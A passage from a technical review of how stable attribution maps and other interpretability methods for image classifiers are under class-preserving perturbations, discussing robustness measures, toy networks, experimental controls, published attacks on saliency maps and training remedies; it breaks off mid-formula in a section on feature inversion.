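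*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is more critical of the methods. It argues that if the questions a map is meant to answer determined the map, a perturbation that preserved the answers would also preserve the map. A map that changes under such a perturbation is therefore evidence that several incompatible explanations fit the same output equally well. This argument works if the map is meant only to explain the output. But a gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and that sensitivity can change while the score stays the same. The experimenter has to write down what the map is meant to show before deciding whether a change in it is a mistake.

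### Matching the logit

Kiourti and colleagues, in December 2025, tried to meet the objection with the definition of similar inputs described earlier, which limits both the change in the predicted class's logit (to δ) and the Euclidean distance between the images. Their robustness measure, OSR, is the average distance between the original map and the maps of similar images:

$$\text{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|_2,$$

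where *g* is the attribution method and $\tilde{x}$ is a similar image. Lower values mean a more robust method.

They produced similar images with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They trained a new generator for every image, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the real examples. Training took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray. They added a penalty for changing the class and a term to control the logit.

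The logit term, as printed, doesn't match the definition. If the logit drops by *D*, the term equals δ − *D* while *D* is below δ, and zero once *D* reaches δ. An image with an unchanged logit gets a penalty of δ, and an image whose logit has fallen by far more than δ gets none. The formula may be a misprint, since the rest of the loss pushes the other way and the researchers report that their generated images stayed within δ.

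The value of δ matters more. The image examples use 5.0, which was deliberately set high so that the risk of changing the class would be the effective limit. If the predicted class starts at 99.9% and its logit falls by 5 while the others don't change, its probability drops to 87%. With δ this large, the definition requires little more than that the class stay the same.

The researchers compared eight attribution methods on three image collections, using a well-trained and a badly trained network for each collection. The badly trained networks had only one or two passes through the training data.

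| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, well trained | 99.1% | 83.9% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy, badly trained | about 69% | 56.9% | 76.5% |

An older measure, sensitivity, compares an image's map with the maps of nearby images in the same predicted class. It ranked the methods differently in the two networks. For example, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, came last on CIFAR-10 in the well-trained network but fourth in the badly trained one. OSR gave the same ranking in both networks on all three datasets, which Kiourti and colleagues take as evidence that OSR measures the method rather than the network.

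I find this only weakly convincing. The true order might differ between two networks, and a good measure should then show the difference. The formula also doesn't correct for scale, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would multiply its OSR by ten. If some methods produce larger numbers than others, that alone could keep their order the same in every network. A method that returned the same map for every image would also get a perfect score. In the researchers' results, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Fidelity measures whether removing the pixels a map rates highly changes the output. The researchers ask whether robustness and fidelity might trade off.

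### Two networks with fixed logits

The hidden layers can also differ when the logits match, and two tiny networks show how much this matters. Both take a two-pixel image, which changes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), or about five brightness steps per pixel.

Network P scores class A by max(10*x*₁, 10*x*₂) and class B by 4. Network Q scores class A by

$$1+20\,\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+20\,\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

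and class B by 1.

| | P before | P after | Q before | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A and B | 5.1, 4 | 5.1, 4 | 1.4, 1 | 1.4, 1 |
| Hidden activations | 5.1, 4.9 | 4.9, 5.1 | 0.02, 0 | 0, 0.02 |
| Gradient of A's logit | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 20, −20 | −20, 20 |
| Absolute gradient | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

In P, the activations before pooling change by only 4%, but the gradient map switches from pixel 1 to pixel 2. The gradient is correct in both cases, because only the larger pixel affects the maximum. But the map exaggerates how much more the network relies on one pixel than the other. Turning pixel 1 black in the original image would lower A's logit only from 5.1 to 4.9, since pixel 2 is almost as bright. The Shapley value, which averages a pixel's contribution over every order of adding the pixels to a black image, goes from (2.65, 2.45) to (2.45, 2.65), a change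 of 8%. Whether the map's large change in P is a fault depends on what the map was meant to show.

Q has the opposite problem. One hidden unit switches off and the other takes its place, so the hidden activation vector changes by 141% of its original length, but the absolute gradient map doesn't change at all. Every sign in the signed map flips, and taking absolute values removes this evidence of the change.

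Absolute values can hide changes in real networks too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. For integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the ranking of pixels by absolute value still resembled the original. But when pixels were ranked by signed value, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

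Both pairs of images count as similar for any δ because the logit doesn't change. The distance that OSR would average is 14.1 for P's gradient map, 56.6 for Q's signed map and zero for Q's absolute map. The one map in Q that doesn't show the replacement therefore gets the best possible OSR score.

P and Q already keep every logit exactly fixed, so a stricter condition on the output would not help. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) describes a way to find directions that leave the probabilities of all classes, not just one, unchanged to first order, but this is a weaker condition than the one P and Q already meet. Fixing the output rules out a changed output as the reason for a changed report. The computation may still have changed, so the experimenter has to measure that separately.

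### Comparing the report with the internal change

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure called relative representation stability. It is the largest ratio of the percentage change in the explanation to the percentage change in a hidden layer, taken over perturbed inputs that keep their predicted class. The paper motivates the measure with a small two-layer network in which some perturbed points keep their class although their hidden activations resemble those of the other class. The main experiments used seven explanation methods, including random scores as a control, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income, so they did not test the measure on images.

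As written, the formula divides entry by entry, which fails whenever an original activation or score is zero, and ReLU layers contain many zeros. Dividing the length of each change by the length of the original avoids this. The gradient map in P then changes by 141% and the hidden layer by 4%, a ratio of 35, which correctly shows that the map changes far more than the activations. The absolute map in Q has a ratio of zero, again the best possible score. Because lower ratios count as better, this measure can't detect when a report changes too little, only when it changes too much.

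Recent work has not closed this gap. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews stability measures, most of which still perturb the input and compare the explanations. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) divide the change in a map into a part from the network's response and a part from their method's weighting of gradients along its path, and they derive a limit for each. Only the second limit shrinks when they adjust the method to weight the gradients more evenly. Dividing the change this way is right, although their analysis covers only that method and gives limits rather than measurements.

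For an arbitrary method, it is safer to keep the two changes apart:

| | Report changes little | Report changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Small internal change** | The method may be accurate, or it may never change | The method may exaggerate, as the gradient does in P, or a small change may have switched something important |
| **Large internal change** | The method may have missed it, as the absolute map does in Q, or the change may not matter for what the report claims | The method may be accurate, or it may react to any change in the pixels |

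A single cell does not determine whether the method passes or fails. Even when both changes are large, the report may have changed in the wrong way, for example by naming a feature that did not become active.

The choice of measure can also move a result from one row to the other. By Euclidean length, the hidden layer changes by 0.28 in P and only 0.028 in Q, which reverses the order given by relative change. Relative change seems the better measure here, because moving the factor of 20 in Q inside the ReLUs would multiply the Euclidean change by 20 without affecting the relative change or what the network computes. When the better measure is less obvious, an experimenter could pick whichever one favoured a preferred method. In a different kind of evaluation, Ju and colleagues could make any of three attribution methods come out best by changing how the test modified sentences. The experimenter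 should choose the layers, the measure and the meaning of "large" before running the method.

A class-preserving perturbation may not preserve the class at half its size, so each size needs its own check. For example, halfway between the two images in Q, both pixels are 0.5, both hidden units are off, and A's logit falls to 1, equal to B's.

### Controls

Controls help decide between the interpretations in each cell. Researchers already use most of the controls below for other purposes, but none of the studies above combines them into a single test of this kind.

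**Matched noise** shows how much the method's report changes under a perturbation that nobody designed. Adding noise to test stability is standard practice; Agarwal and colleagues made 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 test points. Using noise as the baseline for a designed perturbation follows from the argument here. In P, a third of all random changes with the same Euclidean length as the designed one also move the gradient map from one pixel to the other. The jump is therefore a general property of the gradient near a tie and owes little to the design. The noisy images must also keep their predicted class, which can be hard to arrange, as the noise tests by Kiourti and colleagues, described earlier, showed.

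Noise that matches the size of the designed change in the pixels usually won't match it in the hidden layers, where the designed change may grow much more. A second version of the test adds noise directly to a hidden layer. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) does this with the image and weights fixed, although it does so to study networks, not to test explanations. If the noise has the same length as the designed change at that layer, the experimenter can see whether the method's report depends on the pattern of the change or only on its size. Ren and colleagues note that small pixel changes can reach only a restricted set of activation patterns, so the noise may create patterns that no image would.

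**A class-changing perturbation** checks that the report can change. The experimenter makes an adversarial example from the same image, with the same perturbation budget if possible. If the report still doesn't change, its stability under class-preserving perturbations means very little. This use also follows from the argument, and it requires choosing which class to explain. If the image in P darkens to (0.395, 0.39), the classifier predicts class B. The gradient map for class A is still (10, 0), while the map for B is zero everywhere because B's logit is a constant. Switching from A's map to B's would make the gradient appear to respond to the perturbation, when only the class being explained had changed.

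Randomising the network's weights is the best-established control. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from a trained network with maps from the same architecture with random weights. In a second test, they compared them with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. Some methods produced nearly the same maps regardless, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

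In a perturbation test, the experimenter also runs the original and perturbed images through the randomised network. If the method's output changes as much as it did for the trained network, it may depend only on the pixels. But the perturbation was designed for the trained network and might cause a much smaller internal change in the random one, so the experimenter should compare the internal changes too. This extension of the randomisation test is not established practice.

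*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating such a comparison over many random networks. The smallest possible p-value with *B* networks is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are enough to make a value below 0.05 possible. The paper also suggests variants that need less compute, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) identified a weakness in the control, whose results depend on the task and the images. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, passed on specially built tasks with several objects in each picture.

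**Repeat runs** measure how much a method's report varies when nothing has changed. Some methods, such as SmoothGrad, use random sampling. In P, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel and unlimited samples, SmoothGrad's map would settle at about (5.6, 4.4) for the original image and (4.4, 5.6) for the perturbed one. With 50 samples per image, the difference in pixel 1's score would be about 1.1, give or take 1.0, so a single comparison would be almost useless. Using the same 50 noise patterns for both images would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.4. Repeating runs is ordinary statistical practice, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends it to different training seeds, datasets and analysis choices. Even a method with no randomness may give different reports for two networks trained in the same way.

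Swapping activations, an established technique usually called activation patching, tests whether an internal change affects the output. Coppola and Lee's channel replacements were one form of it. In a perturbation test, the experimenter puts some of the perturbed image's activations into a run on the original image. The experimenter has to replace one part at a time, because after a whole layer of a plain network is replaced, the later layers compute exactly what they computed for the perturbed image and necessarily produce the same logits.

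In Q, replacing only the first hidden unit's activation lowers A's logit from 1.4 to 1.0, which removes the entire margin. Replacing only the second raises it to 1.8. These two large effects cancel when both activations are replaced. In P, replacing the first activation lowers the logit by 0.2, less than a fifth of the margin, and replacing the second has no effect. The absolute map therefore misses a change that matters in Q, and its jump in P comes from a minor one. If Q had a third hidden unit with no connection to the logits, replacing its activation would have no effect on them, and a method for explaining the prediction would be correct to ignore that change.

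A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. In the original image in P, pixel 1 sets the logit, but pixel 2 alone would produce nearly the same value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in large networks, where removing one pathway may change nothing because another compensates. Swaps can also produce states that no image can. Replacing only the second unit in Q leaves both units at 0.02, which would require pixel 1 to be both brighter and darker than pixel 2.

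## What happens to attribution maps

Most published tests with class-preserving perturbations examine attribution maps. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers showed that a deliberately designed image change could shift a map's highlighted area off the object, or make the map match a picture chosen in advance, while the network's output barely changed. The standard examples use three kinds of map.

### Three ways to score a pixel

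The simplest map scores each pixel by the gradient of the predicted class's logit, usually as an absolute value. This fails when the logit no longer changes with the pixel's value. Suppose a logit rises one-for-one with a pixel's value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map gives the pixel a score of zero, although turning it black would lower the logit by 1.

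Integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient along the path from the reference image, then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the reference. In the example, the reference is black and the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. The pixel scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the logit.

DeepLIFT also needs a reference image, but it compares activations only between that image and the input image. It replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, and multiplies these ratios back through the layers. Here the ratio is 1/2, so the pixel again scores 1.

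### Moving a map off the object

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked all three methods on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They used 512 images that the network classified correctly, and divided each map by the sum of its scores so that scaling all the scores equally would not count as a change.

Each search took 300 steps, each changing a pixel value by half a brightness level. With a budget of 8 levels, a value that always moved in the same direction would reach its limit after 16 steps, so most of the search rearranged changes within the budget. Each search had one of three objectives. The top-*k* attack lowered the share of importance held by the *k* pixels that had originally scored highest. The centre-of-mass attack moved the map's average position, weighted by the scores, as far as possible. The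 targeted attack raised the scores in a region that the researchers had chosen. In one example, the targeted attack shifted the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck, and the network still predicted "trailer truck".

These objectives need the gradient of the map, which for a gradient map means the second derivative of the network. In a ReLU network this is zero inside every linear region. To get a usable direction, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU during the search with the softplus function,

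$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as *β* grows. The finished images also worked on the original ReLU network.

The researchers compared maps by rank correlation, which uses the order of all the pixels, and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. As a control, they randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by the full budget. With a budget of 8, this alone reduced the average top-1,000 overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. A thousand pixels are about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%.

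By both measures, the top-*k* and centre-of-mass attacks were about equally effective and changed the maps far more than the random control did, although the paper gives these averages only in plots. No attack changed the predicted class, and confidence changed little. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. In a smaller test on 100 images, the attack also worked on deep Taylor decomposition, which does not use gradients directly.

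The random control changed the scores in small pockets, which is enough to lower the overlap, but it did not change the overall shape of the maps much. Similarly, if every score moved two pixels to the left, the map would look the same, but many of its top pixels would be different. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in the centre of mass agreed best with what people saw. An experimenter who reports only the overlap can't tell scattered noise from a map whose high scores have moved to the background.

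### Why designed changes do more than random ones

For a small perturbation *δ*, the gradient changes by approximately *Hδ*, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for the model *S* = *g*(*w*ᵀ*x*), a weighted sum followed by a curve *g*. Every score then changes by the proportion

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

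If *w* has length 1 and its *d* entries are equal in size, changing each pixel value by *ε*, with the same sign as its weight, makes *w*ᵀ*δ* equal to *ε*√*d*. With random signs, the typical size of *w*ᵀ*δ* is only *ε*. The designed change is 388 times as effective as the random one for an image with 150,528 values, and 55 times as effective for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb.

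The calculation is incomplete, however, because every score in this model changes by the same proportion, which would leave the normalised maps used in the experiments unchanged. For the pattern to change, a network needs at least two units with different weights, so that one can gain influence as the other loses it.

In this model, the direction that most disturbs the gradient also changes the prediction fastest. In a more complex network, tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two directions were close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this shows a lack of alignment rather than any special arrangement. That lack of alignment helps explain how an attribution map can change while the predicted class stays the same.

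### Explanations by training image

The same researchers also tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training images that contributed to it. The influence of a training image $z_i$ on a test image *z* is

$$I(z_i,z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where *L* is the network's error, *θ* are its weights and $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to those weights. This estimates how the error on the test image would change if the training image counted for more.

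One experiment used an Inception v3 network with only its last layer trained, on 1,000 images, to tell roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images. The attack changed each test image by one step along the sign of the gradient to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. Over 200 test images, with a perturbation budget of 8, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random-sign perturbations had a much weaker effect, lowering the rank correlation to 0.8 with a budget of about 10.

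In one example, the most influential images for a sunflower picture changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network grew more confident that it showed a sunflower.

This result provides information about the hidden layers that a gradient map cannot. Because the influences are computed using only the last layer's weights, the test image's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the activations of the last hidden layer. The error scales all the influences together, so their order depends only on the activations. If the order changes, those activations must have changed. Their change may be small, because multiplying by the inverse of $H_\theta$ can greatly magnify some directions.

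### Steering a map to a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the final map in advance. They minimised

$$\|h(x+r)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x+r)-g(x)\|^2,$$

where *h* is the map, $h^t$ the target map, *g* the network's output and *r* the perturbation. The second term penalises any change in the output. They set no fixed perturbation budget and instead measured how similar the images were afterwards.

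"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" (Dombrowski et al., 2019) tests an attack on six attribution methods. For each method, the attack altered 100 ImageNet images to make their maps from a VGG-16 match those of other, randomly chosen images. In one case, an altered image of a dog produced the map of a cat image. In another demonstration, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

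Such a small change in the output can hardly account for a completely different map. Some of the six methods also do not simply report the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the class score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.

### The geometric argument

Images with the same logit for the predicted class form a surface. As with the surfaces of constant confidence described earlier, the logit's gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point, because a small step along the surface leaves the logit unchanged.

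If the surface is flat, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the relative scores can't change. On a curved surface, the gradient turns as the image moves along it, at a rate equal to the curvature. On a circle of radius *R*, moving a distance *s* turns the perpendicular by *s*/*R* radians. A move of 0.01 turns it by 0.6 degrees when the radius is 1, but by 57 degrees when the radius is 0.01.

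In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, which is where the gradient jumps. Softplus rounds off the edges, which allows Dombrowski and colleagues to prove a limit. For two images *p* and *q* on the same surface,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta C\,d(p,q),$$

where *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature nearby, *d* is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and *C* depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the nearby part of the surface to be connected, so that such a path exists. The gradient must also stay above some minimum length, because a very short gradient can turn completely when it changes only slightly.

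Two very similar images can still have very different maps, because the path between them along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line. The limit shrinks as *β* decreases, so a possible remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network with softplus units and a low *β*, while keeping the ReLU network for predictions.

A network with two inputs shows the effect. Let the logit be softplus(*x*₁) + *x*₂, raise *x*₁ from −0.02 to 0.02 and lower *x*₂ by 0.02. The logit then stays exactly the same for every *β*, but the first input's share of the gradient map changes:

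| Unit | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 50% |
| Softplus, *β* = 100 | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| Softplus, *β* = 10 | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Softplus, *β* = 1 | 33.1% | 33.6% |

At *β* = 1 the map is almost perfectly stable because it describes a smoother network than the ReLU network. However, it gives the first input a third of the importance in both images, although in the original image the ReLU network does not respond to small changes in that input.

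In the VGG-16 experiments, a *β* of around 1 worked well, and lowering it brought the manipulated maps back towards the originals for every method. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the smoothed maps directly, the resulting maps matched their targets less closely than before. They also proved that for a single unit, smoothing gives the same map as SmoothGrad with unlimited samples of nearly normal noise. Smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50 of each.

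### Putting a number on stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that applies to any attribution method. It is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image, among images within a distance *ε*:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

where *f* is the map. They searched for the maximum without using gradients, computing up to 200 maps per image. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, a ResNet gave the same class to the original and altered images, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps were remarkably different. On handwritten digits, the least stable method was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the image.

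With so few evaluations, the search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. For the gradient map of a ReLU network, the maximum may not be finite, because the map jumps at the borders between linear regions. A large value may then mainly mean that the search came close to a border. Like OSR, the measure also depends on the scale of a method's scores, so comparing methods requires normalised maps.

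### Attacks and noise in 2025 and 2026

The attacks of 2017 and 2019 needed the network's gradients and hundreds of steps. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe one that needs only predictions and maps, and takes a single step. It finds the class that the network ranks second and chooses a picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. It then computes that picture's map, takes the colour values with the highest positive scores, and blends them faintly into the original image. A blending weight of 3% limits the change in any value to about 8 brightness steps, and a weight of 15% limits it to about 38.

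The experiments used a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with one ImageNet image from each of 500 classes. The table gives results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images. In each row, the attack blended in 20% of the other picture's positively scored values. The change in the map is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the total of the original scores.

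| Network and blending weight | Map change, attack | Map change, Gaussian noise | Confidence change, attack (points) | Confidence change, noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 3% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, 6% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.18 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-18, 12% | 86.2% | 77.0% | 7.07 | 2.91 |
| ViT-B/16, 3% | 88.6% | 41.1% | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16, 6% | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.27 | 0.68 |
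| ViT-B/16, 12% | 160.5% | 99.3% | 6.76 | 1.42 |

Pesce and colleagues compare the attack with noise at the same settings and conclude that the attack changes maps more. The difference is large for the transformer but small for the ResNet. At the weakest setting, with 1% of the values and a weight of 3%, noise changed the ResNet's maps more than the attack did (15.1% compared with 11.5%).

When noise and the attack change confidence by about the same amount, noise changes the attribution maps more. For the transformer, noise at 12% changed the maps by 99.3% and confidence by 1.42 points, while the attack at 3% changed the maps by 88.6% and confidence by 1.44 points. The ResNet shows the same pattern. But the stronger noise may be easier to see. The researchers measured visibility with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. At equal settings, the attacked images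 scored slightly lower than the noisy ones for both networks, though they still closely resembled the originals.

The percentages also include changes in the size of the scores, so doubling every score would count as a 100% change even though the pattern stayed the same. The procedure has no step to reject images whose class has changed, which matters at high blending weights because the attack mixes in evidence for the runner-up class.

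Random noise can also displace a map, according to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026). If noise makes a neighbouring activation the largest in a max-pooling window, that part of the map jumps to the neighbour's position, as it did in network P. In a transformer, noise can redirect attention from one patch to another, which also moves the gradient.

The network in that work forecasts weather over France on a grid with about 2.5 km spacing. At moderate noise levels, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the centre of the map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or about four to six grid points. When the network used its own forecasts to predict five hours ahead, the shift grew to about 115 km. Nobody has shown shifts of this size in an image classifier, but the pooling mechanism is the same in both.

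SmoothGrad handles displacement poorly because it averages maps pixel by pixel. If one noisy map has a peak at pixel 10 and another has a peak at pixel 14, their average has two half-height peaks. WassersteinGrad instead finds a map that the noisy maps can be turned into by moving importance as little as possible overall, so it would put one peak at pixel 12. In one-step forecasts, its maps rotated about 21 times less under perturbation than SmoothGrad's, but took 1.96 times as long to compute.

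The gain in faithfulness was small. In the five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 on a test that removes important inputs and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, each with a standard error of about 0.016. The basic version of WassersteinGrad also loses the signs of the scores and, as the example shows, can put the peak where none of the noisy maps had one.

### Training a network to have stable maps

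Smoothing changes how the map is computed without changing the network. Researchers have also tried to make maps more stable by training the network differently, for example by adding an estimate of the curvature to the training loss.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, object that low curvature is not enough if people look only at the highest-scoring pixels. Whether pixel *i* stays above pixel *j* also depends on the gap between their scores. They define a pair's thickness as its average gap along lines from the original image to nearby ones, and derive the lower limit

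$$h_{ij}-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|H_i-H_j\|,$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the original gap, *ε* is the Euclidean perturbation budget and $H_i$ is the gradient of pixel *i*'s score. If *ε* is 0.5 and the norm is 0.3, a gap of 0.10 leaves an average gap of at least 0.025. With a gap of 0.05, the limit is −0.025, which guarantees nothing. Their training method, R2ET, widens the gaps and lowers the curvature together.

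They then attacked the rankings and measured how many of the top 50 pixels stayed in the top 50. The MNIST network in this test compares two digits.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 59.0% |
| Softplus in place of ReLU | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Curvature penalty | 77.1% | 85.2% |
| Best version of R2ET | 78.0% | 85.7% |

On these images, the curvature penalty alone achieved nearly all of R2ET's gain. Other kinds of data give the objection more support. On a bank's customer records, the curvature penalty lowered the overlap of the top eight features from 83.0% to 78.4%, while widening the gaps without the penalty raised the overlap to 100%.

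The limit does not certify an individual map, because an average gap can stay positive even when the two pixels swap places in some nearby images. The formula also uses the curvature only at the original image, so it can fail if the curvature changes within the budget. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many steps their attack algorithm needs to swap a pair or give up, but that doesn't show that an attack must take many steps.

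*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from May 2026, proposes training with a larger learning rate. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the training error, so training tends to settle in flatter ones. The paper links flatness with respect to the weights to low curvature with respect to the pixels, assuming, among other things, that the network is close to convergence.

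Its sensitivity measure is based on how far an attack can rotate the map, minus a penalty for changing the output. Scores range up to about 2, and lower is better. If the output stays fixed, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The networks were trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity | Training cost |
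|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Standard |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Standard |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Standard |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra passes |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Standard |

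Replacing the ResNet-50's units with smoother ones after training made the maps perfectly stable but reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues would use the smoothed network only for the maps and keep the original for predictions, so prediction accuracy would not fall. But a user would then see a map from a network that may be unable to classify the image.

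The larger learning rate performed about as well as the compute-heavy penalty. It also raised the ResNet's accuracy by six points, so the original learning rate was probably too low, and ordinary tuning might have produced some of the same gain. The paper leaves full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work. A more basic drawback is that retraining replaces the network, which is a problem for an experimenter who wants to test a method on an existing one.

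The two recent comparisons also reached opposite results about architecture. The transformer's gradient maps were much more stable than the ResNet's in the Imagenette test, while Pesce and colleagues found the transformer's maps easier to change. The studies used different training data, attacks and measures, so neither result establishes which architecture has more stable maps.

A larger learning rate often fails to stabilise maps made from a transformer's attention weights, and can make them less stable. It tends to concentrate attention on fewer patches, and concentrated attention can shift further. Weights spread evenly over four patches can move by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.87, while attention that is all on one patch moves by 1.41 if it shifts entirely to another. Replacing softmax attention with a version that does not force the weights to sum to 1 allowed the larger learning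 rate to help again, but this change rules out reusing pretrained weights.

### When the class changes and the map does not

A map can also stay the same when the network changes its prediction. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) used three ordinary attacks to make a VGG16 misclassify ImageNet images. They computed each map for the class the network predicted, so the attack changed both the image and the class being explained. For every existing method they tried, the maps looked the same before and after the attack.

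A map that highlights the same parts of a vulture whether the network predicts "vulture" or "kite" doesn't show why the prediction changed, though it can still be useful for locating the object.

Gu and Tresp studied the cause in guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the ReLUs. For images containing several objects, its maps for different classes had zeros in almost exactly the same places. The scores in the maps differed in size between classes, by up to about 80% on average, but the usual rescaling for display hid this.

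Their remedy is to divide each class's map by its total, separately for each colour, then subtract one class's map from the other's and keep the positive values. Suppose the maps for vulture and kite score three pixels (4, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Dividing by the totals gives (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.25, 0.75, 0). After subtraction, only the first pixel supports "vulture" and only the second supports "kite". In the researchers' vulture photograph, the new map highlighted the head when an attack failed and the wings when it succeeded.

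The evidence comes from a short workshop paper and is mostly visual. In the one numerical test of the remedy, Gu and Tresp altered the pixels with the highest importance for the wrong class in each map, and the network recovered more of its accuracy with the new maps than with the others. The subtraction depends on the two maps having zeros in similar places, so it may work less well with other methods. Gu and Tresp also assumed that the attacker did not know about the subtraction.

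Gu and Tresp judged whole maps by eye and saw that a perturbation designed to change the class left the map in place. This is compatible with the random control of 2017, in which noise alone replaced more than 70% of the top 1,000 pixels, because the maps in that control also largely kept their overall shape. A perturbation designed to change the map did visibly move it, without changing the class.

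## What happens to methods that read hidden layers

An attribution map scores pixels, so a change in the hidden layers affects it only through gradients or a similar backward calculation. Other interpretability methods take the activations themselves as input. An experimenter who records the activations before and after a perturbation therefore has the method's exact input and can check whether its output changed too. Most published experiments with these methods come close to this check but don't perform it, usually because the perturbation changed the predicted class or the researchers altered some other set of images.

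### Feature inversion

Feature inversion rebuilds an image from a layer's activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to do this. Another method is to search for an image whose activations match the given ones, while penalizing unnatural pixel patterns.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, applied the search version to images that they had given another image's activations. They chose a source image $I_s$ and a guide image $I_g$ and solved

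$$\min_I \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta,$$

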